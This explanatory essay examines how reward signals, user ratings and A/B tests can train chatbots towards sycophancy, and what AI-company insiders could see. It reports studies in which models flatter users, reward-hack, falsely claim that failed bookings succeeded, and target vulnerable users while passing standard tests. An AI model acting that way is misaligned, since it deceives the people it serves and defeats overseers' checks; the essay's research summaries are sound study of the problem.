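# Employees of AI developers as witnesses to chatbot manipulation that users do not notice

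## Why pleased users do not report being manipulated

Many people now ask chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini for advice about their private lives. Developers adjust chatbots partly based on the answers users like, and this can teach the chatbots to flatter. Flattered users seldom complain, so the best witnesses may be current or former employees or contractors of an AI developer who have access to non-public information about its systems.

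*Проучване*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, retells an example from a Stanford study. A park visitor who could not find a bin tied a bag of rubbish to a tree branch and left, then asked on the discussion site Reddit whether that was wrong. Most of those who answered were critical. GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI used in ChatGPT, commended the visitor's intention to clean up. The researchers gave the story to the model themselves, so nobody knows how the visitor would have reacted to its answer, but the visitor would probably have felt relieved and left the bag in the tree.

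In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) recounted asking ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline and getting back words like "amazing" and "a game-changer". She admitted that the compliments made her feel good until she began to wonder whether the chatbot would ever tell her an idea was second-rate. Most users lack her reasons for doubt, since she covers AI for Fortune and was writing in a week when social media was full of similar examples.

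Researchers use the term sycophancy for the tendency behind these answers, in which a model agrees with, flatters or validates the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. User-pleasing manipulation is chatbot behaviour that wins a user's approval or return visits by influencing the user in ways they would reject if they understood them. Sycophancy is an obvious way to do this, but a chatbot that encouraged a lonely person to rely on it instead of friends could fit the definition without flattering them. Not every compliment qualifies, but empty praise for an outline does when it leads the writer to go ahead with a weak piece she would have dropped had she known the praise was automatic. The definition does not require intent from either the company or the program.

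Ordinary politeness doesn't change the substance of an answer, since a courteous adviser can still kindly tell someone they were wrong. Users can also notice some factual errors. If a chatbot gives the wrong train time, the user misses the train and knows the chatbot was at fault. But a sycophantic answer may contain no false statement at all. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that a standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the user's initial leaning than when it opposed it. Each argument could be sound, so to detect the slant, the user would have to notice which arguments were missing.

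### How approval gets into the training

Developers build a chatbot in stages. They first train a large language model, a program that learns to predict text, on an enormous body of writing. They then adjust it on examples of good answers written by people or earlier models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer updates the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Each score is a reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the qualities the company tries to score, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

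Human approval can enter a chatbot's training by two routes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes the common one, in which developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people prefer, then use its predictions as a reward signal. Developers can also score answers using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as OpenAI did in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days.

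Training can make a model flattering even if nobody asks for flattery. If people rate agreeable answers slightly above blunt ones, each training update makes the model a little more agreeable. The ratings also reflect what pleased someone on reading the answer, and rarely whether the advice held up a month later. Other reward signals, such as correctness, can counteract this, so the result depends on how much weight the developer gives to each. Developers now also train partly on material that models generate from written principles, but Sharma and colleagues judge that human feedback still plays a central role.

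### What sycophantic answers did to 2,405 people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) tested both how people rate sycophantic answers and how those answers affect them. The researchers first measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On everyday requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the action 39% of the time. The paper reports a rate 48% higher for the models, which looks like percentage points because its charts show each model's difference from the human rate. That would put the models near 87%. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

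Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in the United States. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves as the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. One of these (804 people) also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other (801 people) varied whether the researchers attributed it to a human or an AI. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed them or did not. The table gives the difference the sycophantic version made, in points on a seven-point scale.

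| Participant's rating | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, stated author varied | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

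The live chat experiment is the best guide to ordinary use, and its effects were the smallest. Compared with people who talked to the non-sycophantic chatbot, those who talked to the sycophantic one still felt about 25% more in the right, were about 10% less willing to make amends, and rated themselves 13% more likely to come back. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% of those from the non-sycophantic group contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% from the sycophantic group.

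Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise. This supports distinguishing sycophancy from politeness, because the effect came from the endorsement rather than the warmth. People trusted a reply less when told that an AI had written it than when they believed a human had, but it swayed them just as much. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", which suggests that many did not recognise the sycophancy.

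The results call for caution because the experiments measured intentions after a single session and the comparison group received disapproval. Cheng and colleagues chose disapproval because they found that people tended to read neutral replies as quiet approval. The results therefore compare the effects of a chatbot that endorses users with those of one that challenges them, but do not show whether people would have been better off with no chatbot.

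Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people choices drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting the stock market, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then consulted a chatbot and others did not. Although the standard chatbot favoured the user's side, talking to it moved choices away from the initial leaning by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82.3% had predicted the reverse. The chatbot apparently supplied enough useful information to outweigh its own slant, so sycophancy does not reliably make advice worse than none. The evidence of harm is strongest where people ask a chatbot to judge their own behaviour. Few of these tasks involved judging the user's past conduct, which may partly explain why this result differs from findings of harm, although Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant gap between moral and non-moral tasks.

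### Complaints, reviews and rivals

Markets correct a bad product when buyers who feel let down complain, leave poor reviews or move to a competitor. In the live chats, however, the group that came away less willing to apologise also rated its chatbot more highly. Some users are also fond of the product. *Your AI buddy is a sycophant, not a friend*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, cites a survey in which 27% of US adults said they use chatbots for personal, emotional or social queries, and nearly a third of those users regarded their favourite chatbot as a friend.

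Sharma and colleagues had direct evidence on complaints because two of them worked at Anthropic and could study ratings from Claude's users. They used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An automated system labelled those that risked leading users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

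In conversations where the harm seemed to have already happened, approval was again above average when users had adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when users had, for instance, sent a message that the chatbot drafted and then regretted it. The users who pressed thumbs-down were largely the ones who had noticed. These figures are limited because the ratings come only from people who chose to give them, they cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid answer. Still, if users found this behaviour both obvious and unpleasant, the ratings should be below average, but they tend to be above it.

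Competition is the more contested remedy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. When a simulated user pushed back, the version instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement kept far more of its correct answers (81.9% final accuracy, against 59.6% for the unmodified model). But participants rated it lower than the unmodified model, by 0.78 points for respect and 0.64 for satisfaction on five-point scales. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the model expressed it. Either way, a company offering a more candid chatbot might lose customers, at least until it found a better way for the chatbot to disagree.

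Conlon and Schwardmann are more optimistic. When they made their chatbot more sycophantic than usual, people enjoyed it less and found it less useful. They also compared it with 54 other models and saw no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. This is a good reason to doubt that competition will keep increasing flattery, but a weaker reason to expect competition to reduce it. Naveed and Fain's unmodified model already agreed with users' stated views between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time on tests where 50% would be neutral, and making it more sycophantic did not improve its ratings. The two studies suggest that users like a chatbot less when it is much more or much less sycophantic than chatbots are now.

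People can recognise heavy flattery when asked to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated deliberately sycophantic bots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones. Complaints may therefore be effective against the crudest cases. But Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that a developer trying to train sycophancy away may instead teach the model to avoid it only when it would be obvious.

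### What the user, the tester and the insider can see

A user sees only one conversation, from one side. Naveed and Fain gave their unmodified model 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair describing the same conflict from opposing perspectives. In 392 pairs, the model cleared both parties of blame. Someone who read only their own verdict would have had no reason to be suspicious.

An outside tester can give a chatbot opposing accounts and compare its replies. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, then opened a fresh chat and claimed that it had made them lonelier. The first reply began by agreeing with "part of that", and the second began "Broadly, yes". Cheng and colleagues ran similar tests on thousands of prompts. But testers see only outputs, so they cannot tell how many real users received such answers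 or what those users did next, and they can only guess which change in training was responsible.

Testers also cannot see what a company knew. After the GPT-4o episode, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) listed open questions, including what OpenAI's internal research showed about sycophancy beforehand, who approved the release and what score a model had to reach before launch. The answers are in OpenAI's records.

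Depending on their jobs, employees of AI developers may see the reward signals and their weights, or the results of A/B tests, which compare how randomly chosen groups of users behave when given different versions of a product. They may also see totals across millions of conversations, and they hear colleagues argue about what the numbers mean. Sharma and colleagues had 1.5 million Claude conversations to analyse, so they could report that a severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in fewer than one in a thousand, a rate that outsiders have no way to calculate.

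For privacy reasons, the researchers studied only single transcripts, so they could not follow a person from one chat to the next or find out whether a relationship ended because of something Claude wrote. Most employees will see much less than the researchers did. Someone who sets reward weights may never look at the usage figures, and the analyst who tracks those figures may not know that the weights have changed.

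### The four steps that insider testimony requires

An insider's knowledge can protect anyone only if the company has collected data or run a test that would reveal the harm. A developer that measures only approval will have records of satisfied users.

Next, someone must recognise the manipulation. A rise in return visits looks like success until an employee asks why people are returning, and the employees who work most closely with the figures may have bonuses or launch dates that discourage them from asking.

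An employee who notices the manipulation must then be able to report it to a manager, a regulator or the press. Contracts, fear of dismissal and uncertainty about whether the law protects a report about flattery can all prevent this. Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents in 2021, is the main precedent for an employee speaking out.

Finally, someone with the power to change the product must act. Before the April 2025 update, some of OpenAI's expert testers told the company that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway because the users in its trial liked it.

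## What reward signals show the people who train a chatbot

The people who train a chatbot can see pressure towards flattery before any user encounters it, because the pressure comes from reward signals they chose. On 2 May 2025, OpenAI explained how those signals work, a week after it finished rolling out a GPT-4o update that it had since withdrawn.

Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI trains a model on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, the reward signals cover correctness, safety, users' approval and whether a response follows the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. A response may do well on one signal and badly on another, so the company must decide how much each signal counts. OpenAI wrote that these weights help determine how the model behaves at the end of training.

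The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had said only that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

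OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not publish the weights, say what the primary signal measured, or report how the model behaved when trained without the thumbs signal. A commentary on the discussion site LessWrong, *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, also pointed out that OpenAI never promised to stop using such ratings as a reward signal.

### How a new signal weakens an old one

A developer can weaken a reward signal without touching it, simply by adding another. Suppose there are only two. Let P be the primary score that an answer receives and U its user-approval score, both between 0 and 1, and let w be the weight on user approval. The combined reward is

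R = (1 − w)P + wU

In a hypothetical example, a user describes a quarrel in which they were at fault. A corrective answer, which tells them so, scores 0.8 on P and 0.4 on U, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 on P and 0.9 on U. The corrective answer's reward is then 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.3w, which are equal when w is about 0.29. Above that weight, training favours the flattering answer, even though the primary signal still ranks the corrective one higher.

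Training shifts gradually from one answer to the other, however. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard idealised model of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βR), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here R is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developer optimises. If the two answers were equally likely before training and β is 10, the example works out as follows.

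| Weight on user approval (w) | Reward for corrective answer | Reward for flattering answer | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 21% |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 82% |

Flattery nearly doubles between the first two rows, although the weight is still far below 0.29.

The tipping point also varies with the question. It equals the gap between the two answers on P, divided by the sum of the gaps on P and U. If a flattering but plainly wrong answer to an arithmetic question loses 0.8 on P and gains 0.5 on U, the weight must exceed about 0.62 before training favours it. But when someone asks whether they were right to end a friendship, the two answers may score almost the same on P. If that gap is only 0.05 and the gain on U is the same, a weight of about 0.09 is enough. The same setting could therefore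 make a chatbot's personal advice worse without affecting its arithmetic, and a developer that tested mostly arithmetic would miss the problem.

Staff can look up w, change it and retrain the model. To outsiders, the changed answers might look much the same whether the company raised w, damaged the primary signal or rewrote the standing instructions it gives the chatbot before each conversation.

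### What happened when Meta raised the weight

Developers seldom publish real reward weights, but a team at Meta published some in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The team trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's answers would receive a heart-shaped "Love" reaction from users, and used its predictions as a reward signal. They then trained three otherwise identical versions of a chatbot with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on this signal. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. This differs slightly from the formula above because the team added the new weight on top of the old ones and applied each signal to its own set of prompts.

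The Love signal still reduced helpfulness scores, by 4% at a weight of 0.1 and 16% at 0.3, compared with the version without it. When Meta tested the three versions on real users, Love reactions rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The answers also became more cheerful. The signal sometimes penalised justified refusals, since users rarely give a Love reaction when a chatbot refuses a request.

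At the highest weight, the chatbot also began to say goodbye for no reason, and the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Farewells had earned high scores because users often leave a heart at the end of a chat. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted the score to measure. Anyone could notice the needless goodbyes, but a user would find it much harder to notice that a pleasant answer had become less helpful, and only the people with the helpfulness scores knew by how much.

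Han and colleagues' results show what a good internal record looks like, with weights, scores and users' reactions side by side, although they redacted the numbers in a chart comparing predicted with actual Love reactions for earlier models. They did not measure sycophancy, so their results cannot show that the cheerful versions misled anyone.

### What chatbots learned from simulated approval

Researchers had already shown that a model could learn much worse habits than cheerfulness from approval ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained open models, mainly a small version of Meta's Llama 3, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, because testing this on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

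The simulated users talked to the chatbot about their temptations, asked it for advice on risky choices, discussed politics or tried to book tickets. The original model had gone through safety training, and at first it behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds it learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft when users wanted encouragement. It left out the drawbacks of risky choices and agreed with extreme political opinions. When the booking system failed, it told users their booking had gone through, because they disliked hearing about errors and could not see the failure.

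All the users in these first runs rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic by cutting the share of such users to 2%. The background the chatbot read about these users suggested that they were gullible or over-dependent. The other 98% came across as independent and did not reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart, encouraging harmful behaviour in the 2% and giving everyone else appropriate advice.

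Standard evaluations mostly missed the harmful behaviour. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on published tests of sycophancy and toxic language, and when 2% of users were open to manipulation, the difference in scores disappeared. Mixing safety data into the training improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of booking instead.

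A model used as a judge could recognise the more blatant behaviour when it read answers to the conversations used in training. Williams and colleagues noted that only the developer can run that check, because no one else has those conversations. If real chatbots ever learn to target a small group of users, outsiders running general tests are unlikely to find out. An employee with access to the training data would have a better chance.

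The 2% result depends on the chatbot being able to recognise the susceptible users. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested what happens when it cannot. They trained a small model to be empathetic, again using simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0% to 50% and tested the resulting models on 1,000 Reddit posts, half of them by people the community had judged to be at fault.

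With no validation-seekers in training, the model excused roughly a third of the people at fault, about as many as before. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of validation-seekers raised that figure by three to four points. The model still distinguished people at fault from the rest as well as before, but it had become more lenient with everybody. Asking for honesty hardly helped. Among people at fault, the rise was 11 points for those who asked the model to say so if they were wrong and 13 points for those who made no request. When the researchers let the model see during training what each user wanted, its behavior was much closer to what Williams and colleagues had found, and it excused nearly everyone who sought validation.

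So targeting is a risk mainly where the chatbot has some clue to what a user wants, and one that remembers earlier conversations may well have such clues. Without them, the chatbot is more likely to lower its standards for everyone. Zhang and colleagues found that standard sycophancy tests largely missed this too. Both studies used simulated users, so neither shows how many real people reward a chatbot for excusing them.

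### How much of the flattery comes from approval

Some recent work suggests that user approval gets too much of the blame for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, before any training on people's preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In one model, the share of answers that matched the user's stated opinion rose much more, from 81.8% to 93.5%, in a later stage that rewarded verifiable answers.

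This is a good reason not to assume that a flattering chatbot was trained with a large weight on user approval. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because the three models learned preferences directly from pairs of better and worse answers. Yang and colleagues therefore did not test the effect of adding users' thumbs ratings to a weighted mixture of reward signals. A chatbot can also acquire most of its sycophancy early in training and still become noticeably more sycophantic after a late change.

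Who the raters are also matters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found only a modest overall preference for agreement across three datasets of human choices, much of it in cases where the user was right. The datasets differed sharply when a user made an invalid moral claim. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, raters chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In a dataset that recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, they chose the less agreeable answer slightly more often, by 2.3 points.

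Of these collections, Chatbot Arena is most like a thumbs-up button, because the person who asked the question also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this produces more sycophantic models than independent raters would, since people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. If they are right, employees should worry more when a reward signal gives weight to users' own ratings than when it gives the same weight to independent raters' judgments.

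### What an employee's documents would prove

An employee who suspected that training was making a chatbot more flattering might have a record of changes to the weights on its reward signals. The record would show that the company had increased the weight on user approval and when, and messages attached to the change might reveal why. But a weight of 0.1 on a score that varies widely can affect training more than a weight of 0.5 on a score that hardly varies, so the employee would also need to know how much each score varied.

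A reward signal can also favour user approval when its name does not suggest it. In one test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the simulated users' emotional reactions with a general rating of the whole dialogue, using instructions that did not mention agreement. Training with validation-seekers still made the model more lenient, probably because the rater could see how pleased the users were. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly found that grading instructions that emphasised selected values such as empathy and supportiveness produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played those values down. Training with a weight table that lists only "quality" and "safety" might therefore put as much pressure on a model to please users as training with a table that includes thumbs-up ratings. The grading instructions and the mix of simulated users are useful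 evidence of that pressure too.

A more direct method is to give the reward model, the system that scores answers, a flattering and a corrective answer to the same prompt and record which scores higher. Shapira and colleagues did this with publicly available reward models, using 64 answers of each kind for every prompt in which a user held a mistaken belief. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring answer from ever larger batches, agreement with the mistake became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. An internal comparison with a similar result would prove that the company's reward model favoured flattery on the prompts tested. It would also be good evidence of the direction in which training would push the chatbot, but it would not show how far the chatbot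 had moved.

Even a carefully designed scoring system can give a company uncomfortable results. Sharma and colleagues found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred answers that were more likely to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

Evaluation results can show that the chatbot itself changed. The best evidence would come from two versions that differed in only one reward signal, as in the Meta experiment. With that comparison, an employee could say that the thumbs signal had caused a rise in flattery, whereas OpenAI said publicly only that it had probably contributed. A test that detected nothing would prove much less, since both groups that used simulated users found that ordinary tests missed the problem. OpenAI also admitted that its checks before launch included no evaluation dedicated to sycophancy, a gap that an employee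 could have reported before the update went out.

None of these documents would show that a user was harmed. A weight on approval shows that training pushes a chatbot to please people, which it can do by explaining things more clearly or making fewer mistakes. Meta's users sent hearts for encouragement, but also for factual answers they believed were correct. A low weight doesn't prove that a chatbot is safe either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, without any further training, placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

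To establish harm, an employee would have to show that real users received the changed answers and that some of them then believed or did something they would otherwise have rejected. Williams and colleagues knew which users were susceptible because they had invented the users, but a developer's staff would have to look for susceptible users in data on what real people did after receiving the answers.

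## What A/B tests and usage data show, and what they miss

Developers usually try a new version of a chatbot on some of their users before giving it to everyone. In an A/B test, the company's software randomly assigns accounts to two groups. Group A keeps the current version and group B gets the new one until the test ends. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in age, mood and reasons for using the chatbot. If they then behave differently, and the difference is too large to be luck, the new version must have caused it.

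OpenAI runs A/B tests on a small number of users once a model looks like an improvement and has been through its safety checks. It compares the groups' thumbs ratings, usage patterns and choices between two answers shown side by side. The usage pattern companies tend to watch is retention, the share of users who come back within a set time, such as a day or a week.

Before an A/B test, companies commonly decide which measures the new version of a chatbot must improve and which it must not make worse. An analyst calculates the difference on each measure and its margin of error, and a manager decides whether to launch. A harm that nobody chose to measure has no effect on the result. Social networks use much the same process, as Facebook did when it tested changes to how it ranked posts.

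### How a manipulative version can win

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister. Version A of the chatbot tells her she shares the blame. She apologises, the quarrel ends, and she has no reason to open the chatbot again that week. Version B tells her that her sister is toxic. The woman presses thumbs-up and comes back on each of the next three evenings to discuss her sister's latest message. Version B scores higher on ratings, retention and number of messages.

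Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations and found a group of users who kept returning with versions of the same question, such as whether a partner cared about them, even though Claude had already answered it. Some admitted that they were using the chatbot as a crutch. An A/B test would count them as loyal users, just as it would count someone who came back because the chatbot had fixed a spreadsheet. The developer can't tell from a rise in return visits how many users of each kind there were.

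Side-by-side comparisons can miss problems that build up over a conversation, because the user judges one answer at a time. Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, the risk usually grew during the conversation as the user built on each confirmation. The first flattering answer might look harmless next to a more careful one.

An A/B test also measures only the difference between two versions. If the new version flatters people as much as the current one does, the test will find no change, however much harm the flattery does.

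OpenAI admitted that its A/B tests of the April 2025 GPT-4o update lacked the right signals to reveal sycophancy in enough detail. A company could add such a signal by using an automated classifier to label conversations in both test groups, for example as showing emotional dependence. If the labeled behavior is rare, the test would need many users to detect a change.

### How many users a test needs

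Statisticians use a rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

Here p is the average of the two groups' rates and δ is the difference between them. The term p(1 − p) measures how much a yes-or-no outcome varies by chance. The 16 comes from the conventions of accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

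OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Suppose a new version would raise this to 0.18%. Then p is 0.00165 and δ is 0.0003, so

n ≈ 16 × 0.00165 × 0.99835 / 0.0003² ≈ 290,000

The table compares this with other changes that a company might want to detect. The figures for next-day return are invented.

| Change | Users needed in each group |
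|---|---|
| Next-day return rises from 50% to 51% | 40,000 |
| Signs of attachment rise from 0.15% to 0.30% | 16,000 |
| Signs of attachment rise from 0.15% to 0.18% | 290,000 |
| Signs of attachment rise from 0.15% to 0.16% | 2.5 million |

A company interested mainly in return visits might put 40,000 people in each group. It would then expect about 60 users with signs of attachment in group A and 72 in group B. Chance alone often produces a gap that large, so the test would detect the increase less than one time in five. The results would probably show a significant rise in return visits and no significant change in attachment. Both results would be accurate, but an employee would have to check how many people were in the test to know whether the attachment result was reassuring. OpenAI has said only that a small number of users tried the April update.

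Two groups of 290,000 would together be about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, if it has 800 million. Outside researchers could not realistically recruit that many people, and even if they did, they could not give half of them an unreleased version of ChatGPT.

### What a month with ChatGPT did to 981 people

OpenAI has also studied emotional effects more directly, with the MIT Media Lab. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) combined usage data with a month-long experiment. The usage data came mainly from Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for speaking with ChatGPT. The researchers compared randomly chosen users of the feature with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. They ran classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, without anyone reading them. One classifier checked whether ChatGPT had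 called the user by a pet name such as "honey".

A survey of power users and other users drew 4,076 replies. Only a minority in either group thought of ChatGPT as a friend, and the two groups' answers differed only slightly. The survey probably missed many of the people who used the voice feature most, because it appeared on ChatGPT's website and the feature was at first available only on phones.

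The classifiers showed larger differences. The researchers looked closely at about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. Most rarely triggered any given classifier, often in fewer than 1% of their conversations. A few users in the top tenth triggered it in more than half of theirs. An A/B test that reports averages would not show these few.

Usage data can also mislead without an experiment to check it. In a separate set of 398,707 ordinary conversations, most classifiers flagged spoken conversations three to ten times as often as typed ones. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversations. People who want an emotional conversation apparently tend to choose voice. An employee who had seen only the usage data might have concluded that voice made people more emotional.

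Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) described the experiment in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Of 2,539 people who signed up, 981 finished. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a deliberately engaging voice, and asked them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive or harmful use of it.

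People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier questionnaire answers. However, the participants chose how long to talk, and those who started with less social contact tended to talk slightly longer. The correlation between time spent and change in social contact was −0.22, so time spent would account for only about 5% of the variation in that change.

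The experiment is also a good test of whether a popular version must be harmful. Participants averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 4.35 with text, so the engaging voice would have won an A/B test based on usage. Yet at the same amount of use, people with the engaging voice reported less emotional dependence than people with text. This is evidence against treating heavy use as proof of manipulation. But the comparison favors the engaging voice because it leaves out the effect of the extra minutes that the voice encouraged. The tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most became less sociable and more dependent, and the largest share of them had the engaging voice and a free choice of topic.

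The experiment had no group that went without a chatbot, so when loneliness and social contact both fell slightly over the month, Fang and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to ChatGPT or to the holidays. The experiment also lasted only 28 days, with average use of just over five minutes a day. If OpenAI's figure of 0.15% applied to the participants, only one or two of the 981 would have shown signs of heightened attachment. The study therefore provides evidence about ordinary users but little about the small group at greatest risk.

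Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and opt in to it. This is sensible, but companies do not usually ask permission for an ordinary A/B test. A company that asks permission only for experiments on well-being will find it much easier to learn which version people like than which is good for them.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of trouble

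In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that around 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The Decoder, a technology news site, applied these rates to roughly 800 million weekly users and calculated totals of about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI noted that some users appear in more than one category.

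These rates depend heavily on what OpenAI counts. Signs of attachment appeared among 0.15% of users but in only 0.03% of messages, so comparing a user rate from one report with a message rate from another would show a fivefold change that had not happened. OpenAI also warned that its estimates could change materially as it revised its definitions and methods. A lower figure next year might therefore reflect only a new definition, and staff who worked on the measurements would know whether it did.

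A single rate also can't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms, because people develop psychosis and mania without chatbots, and some of them will talk to one. To find out whether a chatbot makes symptoms worse, a company would have to compare similar people who used different versions.

OpenAI compared the answers of different versions of its chatbot and estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the share of responses that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance by about 80%. If the guidelines are good, this is an improvement. But the estimate covers only how the chatbot behaved, and users could remain just as attached to a chatbot that now encouraged them to see their friends.

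### When the classifier is wrong

OpenAI explained that it had to tolerate some false alarms to find most of the rare conversations it was looking for. False alarms can have a surprisingly large effect. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of other cases it leaves unflagged. Suppose a company runs a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity on a million users, of whom 0.15% are emotionally dependent.

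| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 1,200 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Not dependent | about 1,000 | about 997,500 | 998,500 |
| Total | about 2,200 | about 997,800 | 1,000,000 |

Although the classifier wrongly flags just one in 1,000 users who are not dependent, only about 55% of the users it flags are dependent. The company would report a dependence rate of 0.22% when the true rate was 0.15%.

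At a specificity of 99.8%, the false alarms would double, only 38% of flagged users would be true cases, and the reported rate would be 0.32%. A company that raised its classifier's specificity from 99.8% to 99.9% in the month it launched a new chatbot could therefore announce that signs of dependence had fallen by almost a third, even if nobody had become less dependent.

These errors matter less in an A/B test, because the same classifier judges both groups, but they still make the difference between the groups harder to see. With this classifier, a true rise from 0.15% to 0.18% would appear as a rise from 0.220% to 0.244%, and the company would need about 640,000 people in each group to detect it, instead of 290,000.

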